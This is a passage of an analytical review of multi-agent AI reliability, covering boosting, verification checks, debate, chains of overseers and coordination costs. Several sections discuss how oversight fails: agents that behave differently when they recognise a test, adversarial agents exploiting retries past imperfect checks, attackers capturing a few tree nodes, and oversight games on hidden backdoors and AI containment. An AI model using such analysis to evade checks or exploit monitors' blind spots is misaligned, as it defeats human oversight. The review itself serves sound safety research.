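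Nobody has run the protocol on agents. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran the boosting calculations only on artificial labels, to check that their code was correct. They assume the edge rather than measure it, and they point out that this assumption is demanding for programming because almost any random change breaks a working program.

They did test an ordinary revision loop in which an agent had four rounds to repair each task. Some agents were told which tests were still failing, roughly as boosting gives more weight to mistakes. Others saw only their previous attempt, and others saw nothing. The type of feedback made no detectable difference, but the experiment had only an 11% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so this is very weak evidence that feedback doesn't help.

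Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues give three reasons why the boosting bound would not apply to a divided task, even when the system directs new agents to whatever parts are still failing. First, AdaBoost works through a fixed list of examples, while agents often create subtasks as they go. Second, telling an agent to look at a failing test is much cruder than the precise change in weights on which the proof depends. Third, AdaBoost keeps every learner and lets them vote on the same question, whereas a divided task combines answers to different questions, so ten agents that each write one chapter do not outvote one another's mistakes.

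### Boosting inside language models

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adapts boosting to language models by reweighting single tokens. The method fine-tunes a small model on questions with known answers, raises the weight of the answer tokens it predicts wrongly, and fine-tunes another copy on a sample drawn with the new weights. It uses at most five copies. To answer a question, the system averages the copies' predictions for each token, giving more weight to the copies that made fewer errors in training. The combined answers then serve as training data for a larger model.

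The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly when the training and test questions came from the same source. The small models have 3 billion parameters and the larger one has 7 billion.

| Test | One small model | Boosted small models | Larger model taught by one small model | Larger model taught by boosted models | Larger model taught with true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
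| ARC (science) | 54.0 | 57.0 | 56.7 | 58.7 | 59.4 |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7 | 64.0 | 62.9 | 65.0 | 65.9 |

Boosting helped on all three tests, and it closed about three-quarters of the gap between a larger model taught by one small model and a larger model taught with true answers. When the small models learned from easy questions and answered hard ones, they gained between one and four points. These gains are useful, but the boosted small models still got 43% of the science questions wrong. Five rounds are also too few to test whether error falls exponentially, since with an edge of 0.1, AdaBoost's error bound after five rounds is still about 90%.

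The theory behind EnsemW2S is weaker than AdaBoost's. Its proof treats tokens as independent samples, although each token in a sentence depends on those before it. It also requires each copy to make fewer weighted errors than the original model did before fine-tuning, instead of requiring weighted accuracy above one half. On a yes-or-no question, a copy that is right 45% of the time would qualify if the original was right 40% of the time, but a majority vote of many independent copies like this would almost always be wrong. The condition is more reasonable for tokens, because wrong choices can be spread over a large vocabulary. The stated theorem also needs the rescaling factor in each round to be below 1, but the algorithm's update rule raises the weight of wrong tokens and leaves the others alone, which makes the factor greater than 1.

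In *LLMBOOST* (Chen, Ai and colleagues, 2025), each model after the first receives its predecessor's internal activations as well as the question, and is trained with a penalty on the wrong tokens its predecessor favoured. The system then adds the later models' preferred tokens to the first model's predictions. On four sets of arithmetic problems, a single 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 77.5%, two such models with an ordinary vote averaged 78.0%, and two connected models averaged 80.2%. Adding a third connected model raised the average only to 80.6%.

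Much of the gain disappears when the models are compared with one larger model. Two connected 7-billion-parameter models scored 80.2% on arithmetic and 85.6% on common-sense questions, while a single 14-billion-parameter model scored 80.1% and 85.1%. However, the pair generated each token about 23% faster.

Chen and colleagues prove that adding a model reduces the expected squared error if its contribution is a good enough estimate of the remaining error and receives a small enough weight. These conditions assume most of what a designer would want to know, and the result gives no rate of improvement. The design also loses a safety advantage of separate agents, because its models exchange activations, which are long lists of numbers, instead of messages a person can read.

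Models can also be combined as they generate text. Tran-Thien and Nock (2026), in *Mentored Decoding*, use boosting theory to explain how mixing a small model's tokens with a large model's can beat the large model alone.

### Boosting across sources of reasoning

Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, prove a more rigorous result about reasoning traces, the written steps that lead to an answer. They consider several sources whose traces always reach the right answer but take different routes, and a learner that can efficiently imitate any one source. If the learner just receives whatever traces the sources provide, then under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn from the mixture even slightly better than guessing in the worst case. With two sources that cover different questions, this is true even if the learner knows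 which source wrote each trace.

Boosting removes the obstacle if the learner can choose which questions to ask about. In each round, the learner requests a small batch of traces from one source, trains on them, and then focuses on the questions it still gets wrong. The source can change from round to round. Each batch only has to produce a weak learner, so the number of traces needed per round does not depend on the target error rate ε. The number of rounds grows roughly with ln(1/ε).

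This is probably the cleanest use of boosting in the area, but the theorem is about training and does not bound the errors of agents that share a task. The learner also needs questions labelled with correct final answers, and the number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million therefore takes about 10,000 times as many labelled questions, which few real tasks could supply.

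Joshi and colleagues also show that generating a correct answer can be easier than identifying it. In the setting with two sources, an efficient learner can write two candidate traces, one of which is almost always correct, but it can't efficiently work out the right final answer. Several agents attempting a problem may therefore produce a correct solution without the system having any way to pick it out.

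### Which conditions a divided task can meet

Boosting needs correct labels during training. In the Towers of Hanoi, a program can label every step, but such a program can also do the task without agents. Boosting is more useful where people can establish the right answers to past cases at some expense, as tax experts could for a few thousand old sales. The labels have to be very accurate, because AdaBoost gives a mislabeled example more weight each time a learner answers it correctly. Suppose one label in a thousand is false, and ten successive learners, each with a weighted error of 0.3, all give the true answer to that example. Its weight rises from 0.1% of the total to about 17%. False labels are a realistic danger, since the first version of Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues' scoring program rejected 23 of 50 repairs that were known to be correct.

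Severe harm is much harder to label, because a correct output can still contain something harmful and some harms become visible only months later. Boosting would count these outputs as correct and give the agents that produced them more voting weight.

The bounds on statistical risk also require a stable distribution of cases. A designer can come close to this when the plan is fixed and the work is repetitive, for example by sampling subtasks from last month's invoices. This is harder when agents decide how to divide the work, because an early mistake can create situations that never arose in training. Rare dangers are likely to be missing from the examples. If one case in a million could allow severe harm, a list of 100,000 examples has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Boosting cannot raise the weight of a case that is not on the list, and an attacker can later make such cases common.

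An edge on the hardest cases is the condition that most clearly depends on the task. Small steps help because an agent that is usually right on every kind of step has an edge under any weighting. o4-mini met this condition on the Towers of Hanoi but not on Checkers Jumping, where more copies of it would have had no edge on a few steps. For rare severe harm, the hardest cases include ones someone has designed to mislead every available agent, and nobody can measure the edge on attacks that don't exist yet.

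Boosting also assumes that the learners stay fixed once they have their voting weights and do not react to one another. A designer can largely arrange this by keeping the same version of the model, starting every agent with a fresh context and collecting the votes separately, as Meyerson and colleagues did. Letting agents discuss their answers violates the assumption, because each vote then depends on which other agents take part. So does replacing a model with a newer version, which may make different mistakes. The most serious case is an agent that behaves differently when it recognises a test. It could receive a high voting weight for its performance on the training examples and then use that weight to do harm. Boosting has no defence against this, and several copies of such an agent could outvote the others.

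Finally, the standard bounds count every error equally, whether it is a misspelt name or a fatal dose of medicine. Designers can partly correct this by giving severe examples more starting weight, because AdaBoost's training bound holds for any starting weights. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 training examples are severe and the learners have an edge of 0.1. Guaranteeing that the vote gets all the severe examples right takes 576 rounds with equal weights, but 265 if the severe examples share half the starting weight. This is a sensible way to train against known dangers, provided that the learners keep their edge on them. The guarantee covers only those 100 severe examples, and a new danger may differ from all of them.

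## What an imperfect check is worth

Boosting trains on cases with known answers, but a team of agents working on new cases doesn't have those answers, so its designer has to rely on checks. These let some wrong outputs through and reject some right ones. One kind of check is a vote. Another is to have a program, a second model or a person accept or reject a single output.

### Accepting work or redoing it

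Suppose an agent gets a step wrong with probability e. If the check rejects the output, a fresh agent does the step again, and this continues until an output passes. An attempt can pass in two ways. Either the output is wrong and the check misses the error, which has probability e(1−q), or the output is right and the check raises no false alarm, which has probability (1−e)(1−f). Rejected outputs disappear, so the error rate of accepted work is

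e(1−q) / (e(1−q) + (1−e)(1−f))

Suppose 10% of attempts are wrong (e), and the check rejects 80% of wrong attempts (q) and 10% of right ones (f). Then 2% of attempts are wrong and pass, and 81% are right and pass, so 83% pass in total. The error rate among passed attempts is 2/83, or about 2.4%, down from 10% without the check. The average number of attempts per step is 1 divided by the chance that an attempt passes, which here is 1/0.83, or about 1.2.

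False alarms raise both the error rate among accepted outputs and the number of attempts, because they reject correct outputs. If f rises to 50%, the error rate among accepted outputs is 4.3% and each step takes 2.1 attempts on average, even though the check still catches the same share of mistakes. A check multiplies the odds of an error by (1−q)/(1−f), so it helps only if it rejects wrong outputs more often than correct ones.

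Suppose the checker misses half the errors it would otherwise catch, perhaps because it is a copy of the model that made them. The catch rate drops to 40%, and the accepted error rate is about 6.9%. A 100-step task then succeeds 0.08% of the time, compared with 8.7% with the original check and 0.003% with no check.

### What a second check adds

A designer can require two checks to approve each output. If the checks fail independently, a wrong output passes both with probability (1−q)² and a right one with probability (1−f)². The last column of the table assumes instead that half of all mistakes pass every check.

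| Checks that must all approve | Error rate with independent checks | Attempts per step with independent checks | Error rate if half of all mistakes escape every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 1.2 | 6.9% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.4 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.006% | 1.9 | 8.6% |

If a check takes as much work as an attempt, and the second check looks only at outputs that passed the first, the second check raises the total work per step by about 60%. It cuts errors by a factor of more than four unless the checks share a blind spot. In that case it barely reduces errors, and the error rate rises from the third check on, because each added check rejects some more correct outputs while the mistakes that no check can detect always pass.

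Independent checks, unlike votes, can work even when the right answer is not the most common one. On a step like the bad ones in Checkers Jumping, agents are wrong 60% of the time and more votes make the result worse. One check with the same q and f lowers the error rate to 25%. Three independent checks lower it to 1.6%, which takes about 3.4 attempts on average.

*A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (Watts and Sokol, 2026) reports two tests of a loop in which a model produced an answer, six checkers judged it separately, and the system generated a new answer unless at least four approved. In the first test, GPT-4o-mini solved a mathematics problem and a scripted user then insisted on a wrong solution. The model's final answer was wrong in 62 of 100 runs. A single checker, also GPT-4o-mini, rejected 79% of the wrong answers and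 27% of the right ones. With six checkers, 15.6% of 1,000 accepted answers were wrong, at 6.6 times the cost of one unchecked answer. In the second test, an older model had to keep a password secret from a customer. It revealed information about the password in 22% of sampled replies, and in 3.2% of the replies that passed the checks. At the prices given in the paper, an accepted reply cost roughly eleven times as much as an unchecked one.

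A version of the formula above predicted 15.5% and 2.2%, close to the actual results. A more cautious version, which allows some wrong outputs to be easier to approve than others, predicted 17.2% and 4.2%. Watts and Sokol also prove that the failure rate falls exponentially as spending on checks rises, provided that the output most likely to win approval is a good one. From this they estimate that failure rates of one in a trillion would cost 109 and 160 times as much as using no checks.

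I would not rely heavily on those two figures if they came from a supplier, and Watts and Sokol themselves call for tests in each application.

These results come from samples of 100 and 50 outputs. If one output in a thousand contained an error that every checker approved, a sample of 50 would include no such output 95% of the time. Further checks would make these outputs a larger share of what passes, because they would reject only other outputs.

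### When checking is easier than doing

Whether a weak agent can have a high catch rate depends partly on the task. Finding two large prime numbers from their product is hard, but anyone can check a proposed pair by multiplying. Similarly, a timetable can be hard to make but easy to check for clashes. Checking is much harder when the claim is that no better solution exists, or that nothing is wrong.

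Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that the amount of computation a language model performs sets a hard limit on agents that check one another. A model performs roughly N²·d operations on a prompt of N tokens, regardless of the prompt's content, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. One small model always used about 109 billion operations on 17 tokens. A model cannot do a task that needs more operations than it performs, and checking the result can take as many operations as the task itself.

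Sikka and Sikka's main example is finding the shortest route through a set of cities. A checker that uses no bounds or shortcuts must compare a proposed route with all (n−1)!/2 possible routes for n cities to confirm that it is the shortest. For 20 cities, that is about 6 × 10¹⁶ routes. They conclude that one agent cannot in general verify another's answer to such a problem.

A single call cannot carry out an exhaustive search larger than its own computation, so a model's brief assurance that a route is the best possible is not evidence that it compared the alternatives. But the example depends heavily on the ban on shortcuts. A method known since 1962 finds the shortest route through 20 cities in about 400 million steps, far fewer than the small model's 109 billion operations. The model may still be unable to carry out this method, but counting operations does not prove that. In 2006, David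 Applegate and colleagues used good lower bounds to prove that a route through 85,900 points was optimal.

Matrix multiplication, another of their examples, is easier to check than to do. The ordinary method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices, A and B, takes on the order of n³ steps. To test a proposed product C, a checker can multiply both sides of AB = C by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results, which takes on the order of n² steps. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so its chance of passing twenty tests, each with a new random list, is less than one in a million.

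Sikka and Sikka apply their limit only to individual models, and accept that several working together can do more. They doubt that models escape the limit by writing out long reasoning, but this is an intuition, and they leave the analysis for later. Each extra token or call adds computation, and the million-step run used more than three million calls. An agent can also write a program and run it. The limit is therefore mainly a practical warning about computing budgets, and a reason to ask for answers that are easy to check. Checking that a route is shorter than 500 kilometres, for example, takes only some addition.

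Many safety claims have the harder form, as in Yudkowsky's Rubik's Cube example. The claim "This code does nothing harmful" covers everything the code might do, and it often has no short proof.

### Splitting up the check

Designers can divide checks as they divide tasks. Wan, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Time Scaling of Verification* for agents that research questions on the web. Their checker summarises what the agent did, compares it with a list of common failures, and writes at most three narrow questions, such as whether a specific source supports a specific claim. Another agent looks up the answers, and a judge then scores the original result.

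The reported percentages imply 90 answers, of which 42 were wrong. The table shows the catch and false-alarm rates of three checks that used the same model, and what the accept-and-redo formula predicts from those rates.

| Check | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Predicted error rate of accepted answers | Predicted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge that looks nothing up | 14% | 0% | 43% | 1.1 |
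| An agent that checks the answer as a whole | 48% | 6% | 33% | 1.3 |
| An agent that looks up the narrow questions | 71% | 21% | 24% | 1.8 |

The agent that checked whole answers tended to redo the entire task, and made the same errors as the agent it was checking. Checking with narrow questions caught more mistakes but also rejected more right answers. The exact rates are uncertain because there were so few cases, but the judge that looked nothing up was clearly much weaker.

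When the researchers ran the full loop on web questions, accuracy rose from about 52% to a peak of 63.5%, a useful gain but well short of the 76% that the formula predicts. One likely reason is that the formula gives every new attempt the same chance of success, whereas an agent that fails a question once is likely to fail it again. If it always fails a question, any answer that eventually passes the check is wrong. Accuracy on the full set of questions peaked around the fourth round of feedback. By then the checker had triggered most of the corrections it could, but it kept rejecting some right answers, which agents then replaced with wrong ones.

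### Choosing among answers with many weak verifiers

A system can also generate many answers first and then use checks to choose one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) measures how often such a system generates a right answer but fails to choose one. The generation-verification gap is the share of questions for which at least one of K answers is right, minus the share for which the system chooses a right answer. If at least one answer is right for 95 of 100 questions, and the system chooses a right answer for 85, the gap is 10 percentage points. Better checks can close this gap, but they can't help with the other five questions, because all K answers to those are wrong.

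The researchers used 33 verifiers with between 7 and 72 billion parameters each. Some were reward models, which score answers numerically, and others were language models prompted to act as judges. The best and worst differed by as much as 37.5 points in how often they selected a right answer, so a plain average gave poor verifiers too much influence. Weighting the verifiers using plentiful labelled data improved on the plain average by up to 11.2 points. When the researchers learned the weights from only 1% of the labels, accuracy dropped by about 20% on average.

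Their system, Weaver, instead estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. A simple case shows how this can work without labeled answers. Suppose half of the answers are right, and three verifiers make independent errors that are equally common on right and wrong answers. Two verifiers with edges γ₁ and γ₂ then agree with probability ½ + 2γ₁γ₂. If the three pairs agree 66%, 58% and 54% of the time, and the verifiers do better than chance, their edges must be 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, which means they are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time.

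With answers from Llama 3.3 70B, Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics questions, about the same as o3-mini, a more expensive reasoning model. This was 14.5% better than taking the first answer. Running dozens of verifiers on every answer takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained one small model to predict their combined score. It kept 98.7% of the accuracy and cut the computation for verification by up to 99.97%.

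Weaver's estimates depend on the verifiers' errors being independent given the correct answer. Two verifiers that share a bias often agree, and the method can count that agreement as evidence of accuracy and give both more weight. The results show that the independence assumption was a good enough approximation on these benchmarks, but they are weaker evidence about questions that most verifiers get wrong in the same way.

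### Which results to check

A good check that takes too many resources to use on every case can be reserved for cases where agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) calculates when this is the right choice. In the model, nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they share misleading evidence and each is wrong 80% of the time. A verifier that errs on 2% of cases can replace the majority's verdict.

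With no checks, the majority is wrong in 11.6% of cases. Checking every case where the vote is 5 to 4 or 6 to 3, which is about a quarter of all cases, lowers this to 7.9%. Checking the same number of cases at random lowers it only to 9.1%.

The order reverses if stronger misleading evidence makes each agent wrong 90% of the time. Checking close votes then leaves an error rate of 10.0%, compared with 9.4% for random checks. Checking the cases with the largest expected benefit, starting with unanimous votes, lowers it to 6.7%. About 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, because one case in ten is misleading and all nine agents are wrong together in 0.9⁹, or 39%, of those cases, while they are right together in only 0.8⁹, or 13%, of the ordinary ones.

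A verifier that relies on the same evidence doesn't help. If it is always wrong in the misleading cases, checking everything gives an error rate of 11.8%, slightly worse than no checks. These exact calculations use invented agents, so they don't measure how common misleading evidence is. A designer would have to label a sample of unanimous and divided votes to find out which kind to check.

### Debate as help for a weak judge

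In a debate, AI systems argue about an answer in front of a judge who may be less capable than they are. Debate is meant to help the judge recognise flaws that the judge could not find alone, by having a critic point them out. Earlier evidence was mildly encouraging. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) found that when the systems chose which answer to defend, wrong answers persuaded judges less often in a debate than when a single adviser argued for its chosen answer.

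Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate works. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this setup with one in which the proposer argued without a critic. They scored the judges with macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong solutions.

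Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and had no clear effect in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which raised the catch rate in the formula by 7 to 10 percentage points. The false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions they rejected, stayed roughly the same.

In those pairings the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what it had read. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, worked through the problem in at least 67% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in at most 31% with one. Because the same two pairings lacked both a better critic and a judge that tested its claims, we can't tell from the experiment which matters more. Nearly all of the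 gain came from the critic's first statement, so a designer can leave out the later rounds of argument.

Critics help less reliably when the judge starts with a mistaken belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, before and after a debate. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve on their members' initial accuracy.

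The human result is a real correction, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. If a judge accepted and rejected work with that accuracy, accept-and-redo would lower a 10% error rate only to about 7.6%, at 1.8 attempts per step. Debate can improve a check considerably, but designers need to measure the catch rate for their own critic, judge and task.

### Chains of overseers

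The accept-and-redo formula describes agents that err by accident. An agent trying to do harm benefits from each retry. If a check catches 80% of harmful outputs, an agent that makes ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one through. Against such an agent, a rejection should lead to an investigation instead of another attempt.

The checker may also be much less capable than the agent. One proposed solution is a chain, in which a trusted weak system checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimate how often this would succeed. They use Elo ratings, which come from chess. An overseer with rating E_G beats an opponent with rating E_H with probability

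1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

so an overseer rated 400 points lower wins about one game in eleven.

As with the steps of a task, the levels' chances of success multiply, so five levels that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time. But adding levels also makes each gap in ability smaller. Which effect is larger depends on whether the task favours the overseer. If two equally capable systems each win half the time, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed 6%. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58% and four steps 52%.

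Engels and colleagues had models play four games against each other, and fitted lines that relate skill at each game to general ability. They then calculated the success rate of the best chain across a gap of 400 points in general ability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success of the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
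| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI system in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has by far the highest estimated success rate, but that rate is less than two points above the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. In the other three games, the overseer succeeds about one time in ten. Success rates fall further as the gap grows, towards 50% in debate and towards zero in the others.

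These are projections from single games, because nobody ran a complete chain. They assume that the fitted lines continue beyond the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, and that failures at different levels are independent. A weakness passed from one level to the next could make a chain less reliable than the product of the levels' success rates. The opponents were also told to act as adversaries, so a system with harmful aims of its own may succeed more or less often. The percentages are rough, but they give little reason to trust a chain of weaker checkers by default.

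Engels and colleagues compare their results with safety standards in other industries, such as the American requirement that a nuclear reactor have less than a one in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. If failures at different levels may be correlated, each level of a five-level chain would have to fail less than once in 50,000 attempts to guarantee an overall failure rate of one in 10,000. Showing this for one level with 95% confidence would take about 150,000 trials without a failure, whereas Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models.

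## Models of coordination cost

Votes, checks and debates all require agents to pass messages, and the number of messages depends on which agents communicate with each other. If every pair communicates, n agents need n(n−1)/2 links. Ten agents need 45 links, while 1,000 need 499,500, about 11,000 times as many.

A designer can avoid this growth by restricting which agents communicate with each other. In a star, all the agents report to one combining agent. In a chain, each agent passes its result to the next. In a tree, small groups report to combining agents, which report upward level by level until one agent at the root gives the answer. All three arrangements need only about one link per agent.

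### Token costs and reading limits

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, give a simple model of how many tokens each arrangement uses. N workers each use x tokens for their own reasoning and send messages of t tokens. A message uses about 2t tokens, because one agent writes it and another reads it. The context window holds W tokens. In a tree, each agent that combines messages reads b of them, and b is called its fan-in.

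| Arrangement | Total tokens | Reading limit |
|---|---|---|
| Star with N workers | N(x + 2t) | Nt ≤ W |
| Chain with L handovers | (L + 1)x + 2tL | t ≤ W |
| Tree with N workers and fan-in b | N(x + 2t·b/(b−1)) | bt ≤ W |

With 500-token messages and a 200,000-token window, a star can have at most 400 workers. If each worker uses 2,000 tokens for reasoning, the whole star uses 1.2 million tokens, and a tree of the same size with a fan-in of 3 uses about 1.4 million. If every pair of the 400 workers exchanged a single message instead, the messages alone would use about 80 million tokens.

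A tree can grow much larger than a star because each context window only has to fit b messages. Two levels with a fan-in of 400 connect 160,000 workers. The cost formula for trees slightly underestimates the total because it counts the messages that combining agents read and write but not any reasoning they do. This omission can matter at a fan-in of 3, where there is about one combining agent for every two workers.

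Liu and colleagues prove that if the context window were unlimited, a tree could not be more accurate than the best star. The root of a tree sees only summaries of the workers' messages, so an agent that saw the messages themselves could always compute the same answer. The proof assumes that the central agent makes perfect use of everything it reads, which is doubtful for a language model with 400 messages in its context.

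### Error floors for stars and trees

Suppose the workers all estimate the same number, such as the cost of a repair. Their estimates are right on average, each has an expected squared error of v, and any two workers' errors have correlation ρ. Each message also adds an independent distortion with variance d.

A star averages all N estimates. With the distortion added, the earlier formula for the variance of an average gives an expected squared error of

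v·(1 + (N−1)ρ)/N + d/N

The distortion averages out as N grows, but correlation again leaves an error floor of ρv. If ρ is 0.1 and the messages are perfect, the error is 0.12v with 40 workers and 0.102v with 400, close to the floor of 0.1v. A star that has reached its reading limit therefore loses almost no accuracy because of that limit. The limit matters for accuracy mainly when ρ is well below 1/400, and researchers have measured far higher correlations between language models.

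In a chain of agents that only pass an estimate along, each handover adds distortion d, so an initial error of v grows to v + Ld after L handovers. A chain can still be useful if its agents add new evidence or do new work.

In a tree, each combining agent averages b estimates and passes on the result. One level changes the error from v to

a·v + d/b, where a = (1 + (b−1)ρ)/b

The error stops changing when the value going in equals the value coming out. Solving for that value gives the floor:

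d/((b−1)(1−ρ))

With a fan-in of 3 and independent errors, the error floor is half the distortion of one message, and each level closes two-thirds of the remaining gap between the error and that floor. If the workers' initial error is already below the floor, extra levels make the result worse.

A deep tree cannot remove shared errors, even though the tree's floor does not contain v. With nine workers, ρ at 0.1 and perfect messages, a star has an error of 0.2v. A two-level tree with a fan-in of 3 calculates the same average, so its error is also 0.2v, but the tree formula gives 0.16v. The formula is too low because it uses a correlation of 0.1 at both levels. Averaging within groups removes some of the independent error but none of the shared error, which raises the correlation between the three group averages to 0.25.

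Liu and colleagues acknowledge that correlation can change with depth, but they hold it constant to simplify the mathematics. This assumption is too optimistic for copies of one model, because their shared errors affect the whole team. The star's floor of ρv also applies to the tree.

### When a tree of votes amplifies a weak signal

Yes-or-no questions are different because a majority vote can strengthen a weak signal. An agent's signal is the probability that it is right minus the probability that it is wrong, which is twice its edge. An agent that is right 55% of the time has a signal of 0.1. If a message flips the vote it carries with probability ε, the signal received is the signal sent multiplied by the message fidelity, φ = 1 − 2ε.

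Now let three independent votes arrive, each with signal u. Their majority has a signal of (3u − u³)/2. When u is small, this is about 1.5u, so the majority map, which turns the voters' signal into the majority's, has a slope of 1.5 at zero. For any odd fan-in b, the slope is

b·C(b−1, (b−1)/2)/2^(b−1)

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from n.

To include shared errors, Liu and colleagues assume that with probability ρ all b votes are copies of a single vote, and that otherwise they are independent. Copies gain nothing from a majority, so their signal stays at u. One level of the tree therefore multiplies a weak signal by

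α = φ·(ρ + (1−ρ)·slope)

They prove that the outcome in a deep tree depends on whether α exceeds 1. The majority map gets flatter as u rises, so a vote gives its largest gain when the signal is close to zero. If α is at most 1, the signal shrinks at every level and the root's answer approaches a coin toss. If α is above 1, the signal grows until the loss from messages cancels the gain from voting, which happens below certainty unless the messages are perfect.

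For independent agents and a fan-in of 3, α exceeds 1 when φ is above 2/3, so messages may flip fewer than one vote in six. If ρ is 0.3, the bracket falls from 1.5 to 1.35, and the limit on flips drops to about 13%. The same calculation for other values gives these limits:

| Fan-in b | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.7% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| 5 | 23.3% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| 11 | 31.5% | 27.2% | 20.3% |
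| 101 | 43.8% | 41.6% | 36.9% |

A tree above the threshold can still be an inefficient way to gain accuracy. With independent agents that are right 55% of the time, 10% of votes flipped and a fan-in of 3, α is 1.2. Ten levels connect 59,049 workers but raise accuracy only to about 76%, and even with unlimited workers accuracy cannot exceed 94.2%. A star of 399 of the same workers, also with 10% of votes flipped, is right about 94.5% of the time. A designer should therefore use the largest fan-in that the combining agents can handle reliably. If 20% of votes are flipped in the tree, α is 0.9, which is below the threshold, and ten levels reduce accuracy from 55% to less than 52%.

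The same arrangement can reduce accuracy when agents are already very accurate but messages are not correspondingly reliable. If each worker is right 99% of the time and message errors flip 10% of votes, one level reduces accuracy to about 97%, and further levels lower it towards 94.2%.

Like any other vote, a tree with α above 1 amplifies the wrong answer when workers are wrong more often than right, as on the bad steps of Checkers Jumping.

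Trees are also easier to manipulate than stars. In a star of 729 workers, an attacker must control 365 to decide a majority vote. In a six-level tree with a fan-in of 3, the attacker needs only two of the three votes at each level, so 64 well-placed workers are enough. In both arrangements, an attacker can also succeed by controlling the single agent that announces the result. The threshold applies to random flips and gives no protection against an attacker who chooses which votes to flip.

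### Von Neumann's unreliable machines

The limit of one in six also applies to a much older design problem: how to build dependable automata from parts that sometimes fail. Von Neumann (1952) studied this problem in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures given that year and published in 1956. He treated error as an essential part of how such a machine works, rather than as an accident. One of his basic parts was the majority organ, which outputs the value that most of its inputs have.

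If an organ with three inputs gives the wrong output with probability ε, it multiplies the signal by 1 − 2ε, just as a message that flips a vote with the same probability does. Taking the majority multiplies a weak signal by 1.5, so the signal can survive many layers of organs only if ε is below 1/6.

Von Neumann's more practical method, multiplexing, carries each yes-or-no value on a bundle of wires. Random failures gradually make the wires disagree, so the machine regularly passes each bundle through a restoring unit that suppresses the minority. According to Gacs's *Self-correcting two-dimensional arrays*, this construction replaces a circuit of N reliable components with one of order N·log N unreliable ones. The number of calls MAKER needs grows similarly, with voting on s steps taking order s·ln s calls.

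The construction is good evidence that a large system can be built from unreliable parts without being unreliable or extremely expensive. But it assumes that the parts fail independently and that a designer knows exactly what each part should compute. Copies of a language model do not fail independently, and when agents work out their own plan, no designer has that knowledge.

### When a team beats one agent on the same budget

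The tokens that pay for a tree could instead let one agent reason for longer. Liu and colleagues assume that a single agent's signal grows in proportion to x^β, where x is the number of tokens it uses. If β is 0.1, doubling the tokens raises the signal by about 7%. In a tree, each extra level multiplies the number of workers by b and a weak signal by α, so the signal grows in proportion to N^g, where

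g = ln α / ln b

With a total budget of B tokens and a message cost of c per worker, a tree can afford B/(x + c) workers. Its signal is then proportional to

x^β·(B/(x + c))^g

whereas the signal of a single agent that spends the whole budget is proportional to B^β. The first expression is largest when x = βc/(g−β), and with that choice it grows as B^g. Their condition for the team to have an advantage is therefore g > β, or equivalently α > b^β.

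This condition is hard to meet. With a fan-in of 3, independent agents and 10% of votes flipped, g is about 0.17, so a team is the better choice only if doubling one agent's tokens would raise its signal by less than 12%. With a correlation of 0.3 between agents, that threshold drops to 5%.

Suppose β is 0.1, the agents are independent and messages are 500 tokens long. Each worker should then use about 2,300 tokens for reasoning. The smallest tree has three workers, uses about 11,000 tokens and produces a signal only about 2% stronger than a single agent's on the same token budget. With 729 workers and about 2.7 million tokens, the advantage is nearly 50%.

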